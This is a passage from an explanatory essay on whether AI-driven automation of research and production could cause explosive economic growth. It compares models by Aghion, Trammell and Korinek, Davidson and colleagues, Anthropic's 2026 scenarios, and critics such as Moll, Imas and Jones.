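Here $K$ is the stock of machines. If research inputs were constant, an explosion would require $\phi$ to be above one. But better technology raises output, and some of that output pays for more machines, which do more research. Because $K$ grows along with $A$, a singularity follows whenever $\phi$ is above zero, but not if ideas get harder to find so quickly that $\phi$ is zero or less. Aghion and colleagues point out that AI may make researchers better at finding ideas, but it does not change which ideas are there to be found.

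They also show that growth can explode while people still do some of the work, if the elasticity of substitution is exactly one. The condition is

$$\frac{\sigma}{1-\alpha}\cdot\frac{\beta}{1-\phi} > 1$$

where machines do a share $\alpha$ of production tasks and $\beta$ of research tasks, and $\sigma$ measures how strongly ideas raise output. The first fraction is the percentage by which output eventually rises when the stock of ideas grows by 1 percent, including the effect of the extra machines that firms buy. The second is the percentage by which ideas eventually increase when there are 1 percent more machines. If their product is above one, each round of improvement is larger than the last. With $\alpha$, $\beta$ and $\phi$ all at one half, growth explodes if $\sigma$ is above one half. If the elasticity is below one, however, the tasks left to people hold growth down, however small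 a fixed share they make up.

AI's own abilities could explode without GDP exploding too. In another of their examples, AI improves itself at cognitive work until its intelligence is unlimited, but output also requires physical work. If AI can't make physical work more productive, the direct effect on output may be modest. Output explodes only if AI also speeds up research into physical technology (premise 3).

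### Automating production or research alone

The review *Economic Growth under Transformative AI* (Trammell and Korinek, 2023, updated 2025) compares automating all production but no research with automating all research but no production. Surprisingly, it finds that automating production matters more.

When a firm buys more machines today, each one adds less than the last, because there are not enough people to work with them. If machines could do everything a worker does, including building more machines, this limit would disappear. The stock of machines could then keep growing without any new inventions. If machines also got better each year, growth would accelerate.

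Land and other natural resources would slow this down. They receive less than 5 percent of income, so suppose that with full automation capital received the other 95 percent, up from about 33 percent today. With a constant workforce, long-run output growth is

$$g_Y = \frac{g_A}{1-\bar{\alpha}}$$

where $\bar{\alpha}$ is capital's share and $g_A$ is TFP growth. With TFP growing at its usual 0.9 percent a year, output growth would rise from about 1.3 percent to 18 percent, even though the pace of invention had not changed. Fast growth therefore doesn't strictly require self-improving AI. It does require machines that can do nearly all physical and mental work, and AI research may be the quickest way to get them.

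For research alone, the result depends on how much technology eventually improves when research effort rises by 1 percent. In the idea equation, this percentage is $\lambda/(1-\phi)$. Trammell and Korinek take a value of about one third from a well-known study by Bloom and colleagues, close to the 0.35 that Korinek uses in his scenarios for Anthropic. Suppose machines do all research and technology improves by 1 percent. Output and the stock of machines then rise by about 1 percent, and so does research effort. This eventually improves technology by another third of a percent, then a ninth, and so on, for a total of 1.5 percent. Automated research therefore makes long-run growth 1.5 times as fast, but growth does not explode, and it still depends on a growing population.

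They give several reasons why research by AI could have higher returns than research by people. A laboratory that hires more people has to accept less able ones, but it can run many copies of its best AI model. Removing that effect raises the estimate from one third to about three fifths. Developers can also build larger AI systems instead of just running more of them, and a large system may share information better than a large team. Returns also vary widely around the average from field to field. The estimate for semiconductors is about 5, if the industry owes its progress to its own research, and the estimate for AI software appears to be above one.

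Even if automated research has little permanent effect on growth, it could raise growth a lot for years. Trammell and Korinek estimate that if AI software became as efficient as the human brain, the Nvidia chips in existence in early 2026 could run about 10 million virtual researchers, roughly the number of human researchers in the world. That capacity had been doubling about every ten months. A burst of research on this scale might well produce the robots needed to automate production, so research is unlikely to remain the only automated sector for long.

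Faster research could also remove the reason to pay for it. A company pays for research because it expects to profit from an invention until someone invents something better. If better inventions arrive almost immediately, that profit disappears.

### A network of research sectors

The April 2026 working paper *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, 2026) drops the assumption that all research has the same returns. It treats research as a network of sectors, in which progress in one makes research in others more productive. Korinek is again a co-author.

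The model has two feedback loops. In the technological loop, better AI software and chips let the same budget run more AI workers, who do more research in every sector, including software and chips. In the economic loop, more AI workers raise output, and some of the extra output pays for more chips and research. Either loop alone might be too weak to overcome diminishing returns, but growth explodes if the two together are strong enough.

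A simplified version shows how the loops add up. Let $f$ be the share of tasks that AI does in a sector, and $r$ the percentage by which a sector's technology eventually improves when its research effort rises by 1 percent. Growth explodes if

$$f_S r_S + f_H r_H + f_A r_A + f_Y > 1$$

where $S$ is software research, $H$ hardware research, $A$ all other research and $Y$ ordinary production. To see why, suppose the number of AI workers rises by 1 percent. Research effort in software rises by $f_S$ percent, and software eventually improves by $f_S r_S$ percent, so the same chips can run that many more AI workers. The hardware term works in the same way. The last two terms are the rise in output, from better technology and from AI workers doing ordinary jobs, and that output pays for more chips. If the terms add up to more than one, the first 1 percent leads to more than another 1 percent, and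 the number of AI workers grows faster and faster.

The table below uses the returns that Trammell and Korinek report for hardware and other research. They say only that the return for software is above one, so the 1.2 is illustrative.

| Sector | Return $r$ | AI does 5% of tasks everywhere | AI does 13.3% everywhere | AI does all software research, 5% elsewhere |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Software research | 1.2 | 0.06 | 0.16 | 1.20 |
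| Hardware research | 5 | 0.25 | 0.67 | 0.25 |
| Other research | 0.33 | 0.02 | 0.04 | 0.02 |
| Ordinary production | 1 | 0.05 | 0.13 | 0.05 |
| Total | | 0.38 | 1.00 | 1.52 |

If AI does the same share of tasks everywhere, growth explodes once that share reaches 13.3 percent. The full model gives almost the same threshold, 13 percent, according to *Supercharging AI into explosive growth*, a summary for general readers by Davidson, Halperin and colleagues. The close match is partly luck, because in their calibration an automated task in hardware research counts about ten times as much as one in production, compared with five times here. They also find that automating 8 percent of tasks would double long-run growth, so the effect gets much stronger as the share approaches 13 percent.

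The threshold is surprisingly low mainly because hardware's return is estimated at 5. If it were 2, the simplified condition would require 22 percent. The estimate of 5 comes from decades in which chips improved much faster than the number of people working on them grew. Some of that improvement may have come from inventions in other industries, in which case 5 is too high.

### The singularity within six years

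In their best-known simulation, Davidson and colleagues assume that AI does all software research and 5 percent of the tasks in other sectors, and the economy reaches a singularity within six years. Most of this effect comes from fully automating software research rather than the 5 percent automation elsewhere. In the simplified version, software accounts for 1.20 of the total of 1.52. If AI did only 5 percent of software research too, the total would be 0.38.

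The simulation therefore assumes the strongest possible form of premise 2. AI had not reached that point by mid-2026, when people were still better than Claude at choosing what to work on. The last few human tasks may matter a great deal. The economist Benjamin Jones (2025) argues that AI's effect on a research field depends on the share of tasks it does, how productive it is at them, and how much the remaining tasks slow progress. If AI does every task, no remaining tasks slow progress.

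The return to software research matters nearly as much. If it were 0.6 instead of 1.2, the total would be 0.92 and growth would not explode. The break-even return is about 0.68. It would be 1 without any automation elsewhere, so automating the additional 5 percent makes an explosion possible with noticeably weaker returns. Davidson and colleagues estimate these returns from past research, and whether they will last as AI improves is a separate empirical question.

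The date depends on something else, which is how fast AI is improving at the start. Davidson and colleagues calibrate the simulation to trends in AI progress, and those trends are very fast. By their summary, the computing power needed to train a model to a given standard has fallen by about two thirds a year since 2012, and the world's stock of AI computing power has doubled every seven months since 2022. A one-equation model from Aghion and colleagues shows how much the starting speed matters. If $\dot{A} = A^{1+\omega}$, the time until the singularity is

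$$t^* = \frac{1}{\omega\, g_0}$$

where $g_0$ is the initial growth rate and $\omega$ measures how strongly progress feeds on itself. Suppose $\omega$ is 0.15. If technology starts out tripling every year, as AI software does when the computing power it needs falls by two thirds, the singularity is about six years away. If it starts out growing by 0.9 percent a year, like US productivity, the singularity is about 740 years away. Both economies are explosive in the mathematical sense, but only one would matter to a ten-year forecast. Davidson and colleagues acknowledge that an economy only just above the threshold might take many decades to reach the singularity.

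The simulation also assumes an elasticity of substitution of one between the tasks that AI does and those that people do. With that value, slow human tasks cannot hold everything else back, so premise 6 is built into the model. Davidson and colleagues consider such bottlenecks important. They show that growth can still explode if AI takes over new tasks quickly enough, but the simulation behind the six-year result does not model whether automation outpaces the bottlenecks. They describe their conclusions as "a statement about possibility".

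A further assumption is that any number of researchers can usefully work at once. In the standard equation, doubling the number of researchers always speeds up progress by the same proportion, whether there are a thousand or a trillion. Trammell (2026), in *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity*, thinks this is implausible. No number of engineers could double a robot factory's productivity in ten minutes, because they have to find improvements, install them and test them in sequence. AI research has similar delays, because some steps in a training run must wait for earlier ones. A million AI researchers also have to avoid duplicating each other's work, which is difficult for copies of one model with the same biases.

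Trammell's solution is to add a limit on how much research can go on at once, which rises as technology improves. If the limit rises at least as fast as the amount of research effort, the usual results hold. If it rises more slowly than that but faster than technology in general, growth still explodes, but later. If it rises more slowly still, automated research may make growth faster without making it accelerate indefinitely. Trammell still expects that automating research will probably lead to an explosion, but he thinks we cannot predict when from past data. He suggests measuring the limit by giving larger and larger groups of AI agents the same research problem for a fixed time and recording when additional agents stop helping.

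## The case for keeping the task model and changing its inputs

*Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI*, published in September 2026 by Anton Korinek and four colleagues, keeps Acemoglu's formula but lets its inputs rise over time. In the lowest of its three scenarios, AI raises productivity by 2030 about as much as Acemoglu expects in ten years. In the highest, the economy is growing by 15 percent a year. A singularity cannot happen in this model. Korinek also co-wrote the simulation by Davidson and colleagues, published five months earlier, which reaches one within six years.

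The Anthropic Institute published the paper. One of its authors, Korinek, is Anthropic's head of transformative AI economic studies, according to NPR's *A new Anthropic model seeks to test how AI could impact*. Another, Charles Jones, developed the equation for new ideas. Anthropic sells AI, so it has a stake in how large people expect the effects to be. But the paper gives no probabilities for its scenarios, and Acemoglu was among the economists who commented on a draft.

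### Five inputs and their paths

Korinek and colleagues distinguish a task, such as reviewing contracts, from an instance of it, such as reviewing one contract. This separates what AI can do from how often people use it. The exposed share, the adoption share and the saving work as they did for the insurance office, except that adoption is counted in instances and the saving is measured in logarithms. The model also has two new inputs. The first is the automation share, which is the fraction of instances involving AI in which AI does the work by itself instead of helping a person. The second is the number of new tasks for people that appear for every task AI takes over.

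| Input | Mid-2026 | Modest, 2030 | Substantial, 2030 | Extreme, 2030 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exposed share ($m$) | 14% | 20% | 30% | 50% |
| Adoption share ($d$) | 10% | 20% | 40% | 60% |
| Saving per use ($a$) | 0.30 to 0.45 | 0.30 | 0.45 | 0.80 |
| Automation share ($\psi$) | as in 2030 | 50% | 75% | 90% |
| New tasks per automated task ($\rho$) | as in 2030 | 0.50 | 0.25 | 0 |

The modest scenario is nearly the same as Acemoglu's estimate, but over a shorter period. It has the same exposed share and a slightly lower adoption share, and its saving of 0.30 means that costs fall by 26 percent, compared with 27 percent in his estimate. Korinek and colleagues describe the resulting GDP gain as only slightly higher than Acemoglu's. That is true of the totals, but their gain accumulates over six years from 2024 and his over ten. The MIT Stone Center calculates that AI adds 0.12 percentage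 points a year to TFP growth in the modest scenario and 0.07 in Acemoglu's estimate.

The exposed and adoption shares follow logistic curves, which rise slowly, then quickly, then slowly again as they near a ceiling:

$$m_t = \frac{\bar{m}}{1 + e^{-\kappa (t - t_m)}}$$

Here $\bar{m}$ is the ceiling, $t_m$ is the date when the share reaches half the ceiling, and $\kappa$ is the steepness. The ceiling for the exposed share is 62.4 percent, the proportion of US workers in management, professional, sales and office jobs. Korinek and colleagues assume that AI affects no other work before 2030, so they leave out robots.

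Adoption can rise to 100 percent. In the substantial scenario it goes from 10 to 40 percent in three and a half years, so the odds that someone uses AI on a given piece of exposed work rise sixfold, from 1:9 to 2:3. On a logistic curve with a ceiling of 100 percent, these odds grow by the same proportion every year, here about 67 percent.

The saving per use rises by a constant 0.10 a year in the extreme scenario and stays flat in the modest one. No input grows faster as a result of AI becoming more capable. In the extreme scenario, the exposed share grows fastest in early 2028 and then slows, because by then half of all office work is within AI's reach.

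The two ends of the exposure curve come from different kinds of evidence. The 14 percent for mid-2026 is based on the tasks people used Claude for in late 2025, with assistance counted at half and tasks with little use counted at zero. The values for 2030 span the low to high end of what Eloundou and colleagues judged language models could do, in the same study that Acemoglu used. So some of the rise from 14 to 30 percent probably reflects the change from measuring use to judging ability. This change doesn't affect the gain in 2030, but it makes the growth before then look faster. Even the extreme scenario takes its exposed share from ratings made in 2023, not from any trend in AI progress.

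### From the inputs to TFP

For the substantial scenario, multiplying the first three inputs by labour's 60 percent share of costs gives the 0.032 calculated earlier. The exact solution also allows for shifts in spending. Before any gain from research, it is

$$\Delta \ln TFP = -2 \ln\left[0.4 + 0.6\left(1 - md\,(1 - e^{-a/2})\right)\right]$$

which comes to 0.029 for the same inputs. Their results table has 3.1 percent, because it converts logarithms to percentages and adds a small gain from faster research.

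The MIT Stone Center repeats the published gains but also lists the products of the four inputs, which are slightly higher. The two sets differ by a full percentage point only in the extreme scenario.

| Effect by the start of 2030 | Modest | Substantial | Extreme |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of people's work done with AI | 4% | 12% | 30% |
| TFP gain, product of the inputs | 0.72% | 3.24% | 14.4% |
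| TFP gain, published result | 0.7% | 3.1% | 13.4% |
| GDP gain | 1.6% | 8.3% | 32.4% |
| GDP growth over the last year | 2.4% | 5.4% | 15.4% |
| Unemployment rate | 3.9% | 4.6% | 11.9% |

With the substantial scenario's inputs for mid-2026, the product is 0.6 × 0.14 × 0.10 × 0.35, or about 0.003, implying that AI had already raised TFP by 0.3 percent. That is nearly half of what Acemoglu expected over a decade. Getting from 0.3 to 3.2 percent requires an elevenfold increase in three and a half years. Measured in logarithms, adoption accounts for 58 percent of that increase, exposure for 32 percent and the saving for 10 percent. Adoption accounts for about half even in the extreme scenario.

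More capable AI is therefore not enough to produce the extreme scenario's gain. Combining that scenario's exposed share and saving with the modest scenario's adoption gives 0.6 × 0.50 × 0.20 × 0.80, a TFP gain of about 5 percent instead of 14. Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark seems to expect something like this. He told NPR that the technology will improve very fast but "make its way into the economy more slowly".

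The data available in 2026 can't show which of the three paths the economy is on, because they all start from the same exposure and adoption and diverge mainly after 2027. In Axios' *New research sketches out how AI might reshape the economy* (2026), Korinek says the next year or two will show how fast capabilities, adoption and productivity gains are rising. Unrelated economic shocks could hide the early signs.

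### Asking the public for inputs

The formula works with anyone's estimates, so Korinek and colleagues also tried the public's. In August 2026 the polling company Morning Consult surveyed 10,980 American adults for them. Respondents predicted when AI would be able to do each of eight tasks as well as a professional, from writing routine emails to making a Nobel-level discovery. They also predicted how much people would use it, how much time it would save and whether it would work alone.

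The median answers imply an exposed share of 44 percent, an adoption share of 40 percent and a saving of 0.44. When the researchers ran each person's answers through the model, the median GDP gain was 8.6 percent, close to the substantial scenario. The middle half of the results ran from 3 to 19 percent.

The results depend heavily on how the survey questions are worded. Office and professional workers' answers about the eight tasks imply that AI will be able to do 71 percent of such work by 2030. When asked about their own working hours, the same workers gave a median answer of 27 percent. Using 27 percent would lower the exposed share to about 17 percent and the TFP gain from 4.6 to 1.8 percent. Workers may underrate what AI can do in their own jobs, or overrate it in jobs they know less well. Either way, the survey measures what people expect and is weak evidence of what AI will do.

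### Why GDP rises by more than TFP

In the substantial scenario, GDP rises by 8.3 percent and TFP by only 3.1 percent. Most of the difference comes from capital deepening, as firms build data centres and other equipment until the capital stock is 13.8 percent larger than it would have been without AI. Capital earns about 42 percent of income on average, so this increase contributes 5.4 log points to GDP. TFP contributes another 3.0, and higher unemployment subtracts about 0.5, for a total of 8.0 log points, or 8.3 percent.

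Dividing the TFP gain by the labour share, as Acemoglu does to estimate the GDP gain, would give only 5.2 percent. The rest comes from AI replacing people. Suppose the insurance office stops paying a clerk $3,000 a month and rents software and computing power for $3,000 instead. Its costs stay the same, and so does TFP. But the clerk can take another job, and whatever she produces there adds to GDP. However, this requires the country to have more computers, which someone has to pay for.

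If the price of renting capital stayed constant, output per worker would rise by approximately

$$mda + (1-\rho)\,\psi\, md - (1-\sigma)\,\psi\, mda$$

where $\sigma$ is the elasticity of substitution, 0.5. For the substantial scenario the terms are 0.054, 0.068 and 0.020, so the total is about 0.10. The middle term is the work that passes from people to machines. It is the largest of the three, and it does not depend on how much AI saves. Much of the forecast for GDP therefore rests on the automation share and the number of new tasks, which have no first-order effect on TFP.

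The formula also implies, oddly, that GDP rises less when AI creates more new tasks, because people keep more of the work and firms need less capital. Korinek and colleagues assume that new tasks cost as much as the remaining human tasks and add nothing else to output. So none of the three scenarios covers the valuable new tasks that Acemoglu would expect to bring the large gains.

Capital becomes more expensive in the scenarios, by an amount that depends on how easily the economy can add more of it. Korinek and colleagues assume that the capital stock rises by 3 percent for every 1 percent rise in the rental price. If it rises by only 1 percent instead, the GDP gain in the extreme scenario falls from 32 to 21 percent. If unlimited capital is available at a constant price, the gain rises to 43 percent.

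The 3 percent assumption implies more investment than five years of saving at historical rates would fund. Korinek and colleagues defend it by arguing that investors anywhere in the world can finance computing power and that companies can build it in a year or two. But the extreme scenario requires 56 percent more capital than an economy without AI would have in 2030. At the paper's ratio of capital to GDP, that is roughly $66 trillion at 2025 prices, or two years of American output, and nearly all of it would have to be built after mid-2026. Cheaper chips might reduce the cost, but the model has only one kind of capital and no separate price for chips. The extreme scenario's GDP gain is therefore much less certain than its TFP gain, which hardly depends on the supply of capital.

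Owners of capital would also receive almost all of the extra income. In the extreme scenario, workers' share of income falls from 60 to 45 percent while GDP rises by a third, so their total pay is about what it would have been without AI. Office and professional workers earn 11.5 percent less than they otherwise would, and all other workers earn 34 percent more because their labour becomes relatively scarce.

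### Why faster research adds so little

Korinek and colleagues assume that AI does not change the share of GDP that goes to research, so research effort rises in proportion to GDP. In the extreme scenario, research effort is 0.28 log points, or 32 percent, higher in 2030. With the long-run elasticity of 0.35, the stock of ideas eventually rises by 0.28 × 0.35 log points, or about 10 percent, but by 2030 it is only 0.6 percent higher.

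The effect is small partly because it is slow. If research effort rises once and stays higher, the stock of ideas closes about 4.8 percent of the gap to its new long-run path each year, so half the adjustment takes more than 14 years. Most of the extra research also comes near the end of the scenario. In the year to 2030, the stock of ideas grows by 2.0 percent instead of 1.7 percent.

The size of the increase in research matters just as much. In this model, AI speeds up research only by making the whole economy larger, so research gains no more than construction does. Trammell and Korinek estimated that AI software as efficient as the human brain could double the world's research workforce using the chips available in early 2026. If research effort doubled at the start of 2027 and stayed there, then by the same equation the stock of ideas would be 4.5 percent higher after three years, more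 than seven times the increase in the extreme scenario. TFP would rise by about 2.6 percent, nearly as much as the total rise in the substantial scenario.

A doubling may be too much to expect so soon, and with $\lambda$ set to one, the equation leaves out duplicated work. Korinek and colleagues also point out that physical tasks hold research back. But the 0.6 percent result depends heavily on how they chose to include AI in research, so it is poor evidence that research will matter little by 2030.

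They acknowledge that it is probably a lower bound. New ideas in their model make people more productive but don't improve AI, so the model lacks the technological loop of Davidson and colleagues and cannot produce a singularity.

### Other omissions and criticisms

The model, like Acemoglu's, omits improvements in work that machines were already doing before 2024. It treats computing power like any other capital. Korinek and colleagues stop at 2030 largely because they expect robots to matter after that.

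Anthropic's *What will our economic future look like?*, the web page where readers can enter their own inputs, lists criticisms from the economists who read the draft. More than one thought the model might underestimate how much AI could speed up technological progress. Some regarded the extreme scenario as a thought experiment, while others thought the modest one understated what the data already showed. Some doubted that occupations exposed to AI would shrink. Cheaper legal advice, for example, could bring in enough new clients to create more work for lawyers. The model rules this out by treating tasks as complements, so demand for a cheaper task rises by less than its price falls.

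Reviewers also wanted Anthropic to be clearer that the model leaves out the extra demand created by building data centres. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic’s new research maps three wildly different futures for the AI economy*, argues that it leaves out lost demand too. The model calculates what the economy can produce but not whether anyone can afford to buy it, and mass unemployment would normally reduce spending. This matters most for the extreme scenario, where nearly one in five office and professional workers is unemployed.

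Nolan also reports that the economists Ben Moll and Alex Imas reject forecasts of double-digit growth within the next decade. Moll, who had commented on the draft, thinks explosive growth would need five things to go right, including much faster adoption than any earlier technology achieved, enough demand for the extra output, and AI that improves itself through automated research. The extreme scenario assumes all three.

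The model's 15.4 percent growth is for a single year, however. Anthropic's page correctly says that the economy would double every four and a half years at this rate, but in the model the rate could not last that long. AI can do at most 62.4 percent of people's work, and it already does 30 percent by 2030. The exposure and adoption curves would soon flatten, which would slow growth.

### Changing the inputs or changing the model

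Someone who already knows how AI's abilities will develop can calculate the effect on GDP without knowing why they developed that way. If 50 percent of tasks are exposed to AI in 2030, the effect is the same whether people or AI systems did the research that made this possible. Economists can therefore represent much of what self-improving AI might change by putting larger inputs into the existing formula.

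| Possible effect of self-improving AI | How an economist could include it |
|---|---|
| AI can do more kinds of office work | Raise the exposed share |
| Each use saves more | Raise the saving |
| AI needs less supervision | Raise the automation share |
| AI makes itself easier for firms to adopt | Raise the adoption share |
| AI speeds up research in other fields | Add a separate path for research effort |
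| AI learns to do physical work | Extend the exposed share beyond office jobs |
| AI makes valuable new tasks possible | Change the model so that new tasks raise output |
| Better AI brings the next improvement forward | Change the model so that AI progress depends on earlier progress |
| Income from AI pays for more AI research | Change the model so that investment affects AI progress |

The test of capital supply shows what the model leaves out without those last two changes. When Korinek and colleagues make capital harder to add, the extreme scenario has 34 percent more capital in 2030 instead of 56 percent, but AI is just as capable. In practice, a shortage of computing power would slow AI research, delaying the models of 2028 and the later models they were supposed to help build.

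Anthropic's page says the extreme scenario "would likely require recursively self-improving AI", but doesn't specify how much of the research AI would have to do. The model can't be used to test this claim, because Korinek and colleagues chose an exposed share of 50 percent and a saving of 0.80 for 2030, and those numbers would produce the same GDP if AI had stopped contributing to its own development in 2026. They write that one can think of the gains from self-improvement as "hard-coded" into the saving. The scenario therefore shows what very capable AI might do to the economy, but it isn't evidence that AI will improve itself that quickly.

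*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, by Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, aims to forecast AI's improvement. Two researchers at METR, an organisation that assesses the risks of advanced AI, helped to write it because METR wants to know whether progress in AI capabilities will accelerate (METR, 2026). Economists could use such a model to generate the paths for exposure and savings that Korinek and colleagues now choose by hand. To include the feedback from economic growth to AI progress, they would also have to work out how much of the extra GDP goes back into AI research and how much computing power that spending buys.

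## The case that slow tasks hold growth down even if AI capabilities surge

Even if AI improves itself quickly, growth could stay modest, because output also depends on tasks that AI does slowly or not at all. Ben Moll and Alex Imas (2026), in *Will AI soon lead to double-digit growth?*, call themselves "extremely bullish on AI" and say its capabilities are already exploding. They still think growth above 10 percent a year is extremely unlikely in advanced economies over the next 10 to 15 years. They suggest 4 to 5 percent as a more reasonable baseline, but stress that the uncertainty is enormous and that this is not a forecast.

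Moll and Imas are mainly answering people in the AI industry. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has said that AI could push growth to between 10 and 15 percent a year, and the former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner has written of 30 percent or more. Moll and Imas recommend thinking about how rich people would become before thinking about growth rates. If people are twice as rich in 15 years, growth has averaged 4.7 percent a year. Being ten times as rich would take 16.6 percent a year, and another 15 years at that rate would make them a hundred times as rich. This is a useful check on careless forecasts, but it relies on our sense of what is plausible. For most people that sense comes from a long period of 2 percent growth, so it can't tell us whether AI will end that period.

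### Five assumptions behind double-digit growth

Moll and Imas accept that growth could explode in theory, even in a textbook model with innocuous-looking numbers. They argue that such models rely on five assumptions, which must all hold:

1. AI automates work quickly and across the whole economy.
2. People keep spending heavily on the things AI automates.
3. Someone can buy the extra output, and firms invest to produce it.
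4. Cyberattacks that use AI do not destroy much economic value.
5. AI automates research, so technology improves explosively.

The second assumption could fail because AI succeeds in making some work very cheap. AI Frontiers' *How AI Could Benefit Workers, Even If It Displaces Most Jobs* points out that households spend far more on housing, transport or restaurant meals than on computers and software. Computers do a huge amount of work, but so cheaply that they account for little spending. If AI makes legal advice nearly free, people will spend more of their money on whatever is still expensive, such as land or services they want from a person, and further progress in legal advice will then add little to GDP.

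The third assumption concerns the lost demand that Nolan warned about. Income that no longer goes to workers goes to the owners of machines, who can spend or invest it. Demand falls short only if the owners save more of it than workers would and firms don't invest the savings. The writer Martin Ford, quoted in Ghosts of Electricity's *Can advanced AI lead to negative economic growth?*, therefore goes too far in arguing that an automated mass-market economy must eventually decline.

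The first two of the five assumptions matter most, and both depend on how much of the economy still relies on slow tasks. The fifth is not strictly necessary, because growth rises to about 18 percent without faster invention in Trammell and Korinek's case of fully automated production.

Moll has also bet on his view. Under the terms in *Bet on Explosive AI-Driven Growth* (2026), he will pay the philosopher William MacAskill $40,000 if US output per person grows by 15 percent within a year at any point up to the end of 2033. Otherwise MacAskill pays him $10,000. They measure growth from the previous peak, so a rebound from a recession does not count. Three other people, not including Imas, made bets on the same terms.

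At these odds, the bet is worth taking for Moll if he thinks the chance of such growth is below 20 percent. The bet tests only part of his position, because he would win even if the economy grew by 12 percent every year. Korinek and colleagues' extreme scenario, with GDP growth of 15.4 percent in one year, would be close to the bet's threshold after deducting population growth.

Other economists may be even more cautious. For *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* (2026), Karger, Kuusela and colleagues asked experts what they expected under different rates of AI progress. According to Marginal Revolution's *Economists on AI and economic growth and employment* (2026), the economists predicted growth of only 3.5 percent a year by 2050 even if AI progress up to 2030 was extremely rapid. Most of the variation in their forecasts came from different beliefs about what capable AI would do to the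 economy, while disagreement about AI's capabilities explained only 5.2 percent.

### What happens when some tasks become free

Rapid progress can have a limited effect on output. Suppose labour is the only input, anyone can do any task, and the elasticity of substitution between tasks is 0.5. AI then cuts the cost of tasks that account for 12 percent of spending to a tenth of its previous level. The natural logarithm of 10 is 2.30, so Hulten's theorem gives a log increase in output of 0.12 × 2.30 = 0.276, or 32 percent.

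The exact answer comes from

$$\frac{Y_{\text{new}}}{Y_{\text{old}}} = \left(1 - s + s\,c^{\,1-\sigma}\right)^{-1/(1-\sigma)}$$

where $s$ is the group's share of spending, $c$ its new cost as a fraction of the old one, and $\sigma$ the elasticity. With $s$ = 0.12, $c$ = 0.1 and $\sigma$ = 0.5, output rises by 19 percent. Hulten's theorem gives too much because it keeps the spending share at 12 percent. In fact the share falls to about 4 percent as the tasks get cheaper. Its average along the way is 7.4 percent, and 0.074 × 2.30 gives the correct 19 percent.

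David Baqaee and Emmanuel Farhi proved a general version of this in *The Macroeconomic Impact of Microeconomic Shocks* (2019). For any efficient economy, they add a second term to Hulten's formula:

$$\Delta \ln Y \approx \delta\,\Delta \ln z + \frac{1}{2}\,\frac{d\delta}{d \ln z}\,(\Delta \ln z)^2$$

Here $z$ is the productivity of an activity and $\delta$ is its sales as a share of GDP. The new term depends on how that share changes with productivity. In the example the term is negative, so the theorem overstates large gains. It also understates large losses, such as the loss from the cut in oil supply. But one extra term is not enough for a tenfold change, because it lowers the estimate from 32 to 15 percent. That is too low, since the share falls more slowly as it gets smaller.

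Whether the approximation overstates or understates the gain depends on how economists measure the saving. Korinek and colleagues use logarithms, as the example does. Acemoglu multiplies by the percentage saved, which in the example would give 0.12 × 0.90, or about 11 percent, well below the true gain. For savings as small as his, the choice hardly matters. With his inputs and an elasticity of 0.5, his method gives 0.66 percent, the logarithmic version gives 0.72 percent, and the exact formula gives 0.69 percent. So anyone who thinks his estimate is far too low has to dispute the inputs rather than the approximation.

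If the tasks in the example become completely free, output rises by only 29 percent. The table shows how many times larger output becomes as the share of free tasks grows.

| Share of tasks that become free | Elasticity 0.5 | Elasticity 0.3 | Elasticity 0.5, freed workers stay idle |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12% | 1.29 | 1.20 | 1.14 |
| 50% | 4 | 2.7 | 2 |
| 90% | 100 | 27 | 10 |
| 99% | 10,000 | 720 | 100 |

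Raising the share of automated tasks from 90 to 99 percent multiplies output by as much as automating the first 90 percent did, because each step leaves workers with a tenth as many tasks. Even infinite productivity on a fixed set of automated tasks therefore has a limited effect, and larger gains depend on how far automation spreads.

The example also gives the share of tasks AI would have to take over to reach Moll and Imas's output levels. With an elasticity of 0.5 and no other source of growth, output doubles once 29 percent of tasks are free and rises tenfold once 68 percent are. Growth of 16.6 percent a year for 15 years is a tenfold rise, so anyone who expects it must also expect AI to do roughly two thirds of all tasks at almost no cost, or another source of growth to make up the difference.

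### Infinite software and idle workers

In *A.I. and Our Economic Future* (2026), Charles Jones illustrates weak links with computers, which can invert a matrix very quickly, while people still have to decide which matrix to invert. In a May 2026 talk, Jones gave the example of software, which is about 2 percent of US GDP. He calculated that unlimited free software would make people only about 2 percent richer.

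The published version of his essay contains a larger calculation, in which GDP would rise by 19 percent if AI replaced all cognitive labour, assumed to be half of the economy's inputs. Conversable Economist's *Growth effects of AI modest for a decade or two at least* (2026), a blog post by the managing editor of the journal that published the essay, reports this calculation.

This figure is low partly because the formula behind it holds the output of every other task fixed. Jones and Tonetti (2026), in *Past Automation and Future A.I.*, give the formula as

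$$\frac{Y_{\text{new}}}{Y_{\text{old}}} = \left(\frac{1}{1-s}\right)^{\sigma/(1-\sigma)}$$

With $s$ at one half, an elasticity of 0.2 gives the 19 percent rise in output. This assumes, as in the last column of the table, that the people who used to do cognitive work add nothing elsewhere. If labour were the only input and they could all move to the remaining tasks, output would rise by 138 percent with the same elasticity.

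The truth should lie somewhere between. An accountant can't become an electrician in a month, and new electricians need vans and tools. But over ten or twenty years many people would change jobs, so 19 percent is a poor long-run estimate. Jones and Tonetti present such calculations as a warm-up, and their main model lets workers move.

### Automation since 1950

In that model, machines or people do each task, whichever is cheaper, and the elasticity of substitution between tasks is 0.3. A firm switches from workers to machines when the two cost the same, so the switch itself does not raise productivity. Productivity rises afterwards because machines keep improving and people hardly do. Jones and Tonetti estimate that in US private business, machines' productivity at a given task has grown at least 3.6 percentage points a year faster than people's.

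By their measure, machines did about a third of tasks in 1950 and 81 percent in 2023. They estimate that if machines had improved just as fast but had never taken over another task after 1950, at least 87 percent of TFP growth up to 2023 would have been lost. Machines would have become very good at the tasks they already did in 1950, but those tasks would have made up a shrinking share of firms' spending.

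Although the paper is about slow growth, this result supports the critics of static estimates. An economist who had fixed the list of automatable tasks in 1950 would have missed most of the growth of the next seven decades. The error is smaller over a shorter period, and Acemoglu forecasts only ten years ahead, but using his estimate for longer than that repeats the mistake.

The weakest part of the evidence is the count of automated tasks. Jones and Tonetti asked ChatGPT to list the essential tasks in each sector and estimate how much of each task machines did in each decade. They call this a "heroic measurement". If automation was half as fast as ChatGPT reported, the minimum gap between machines and people falls from 3.6 points a year to 0.1, and most of the historical finding disappears.

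### How fast growth could accelerate

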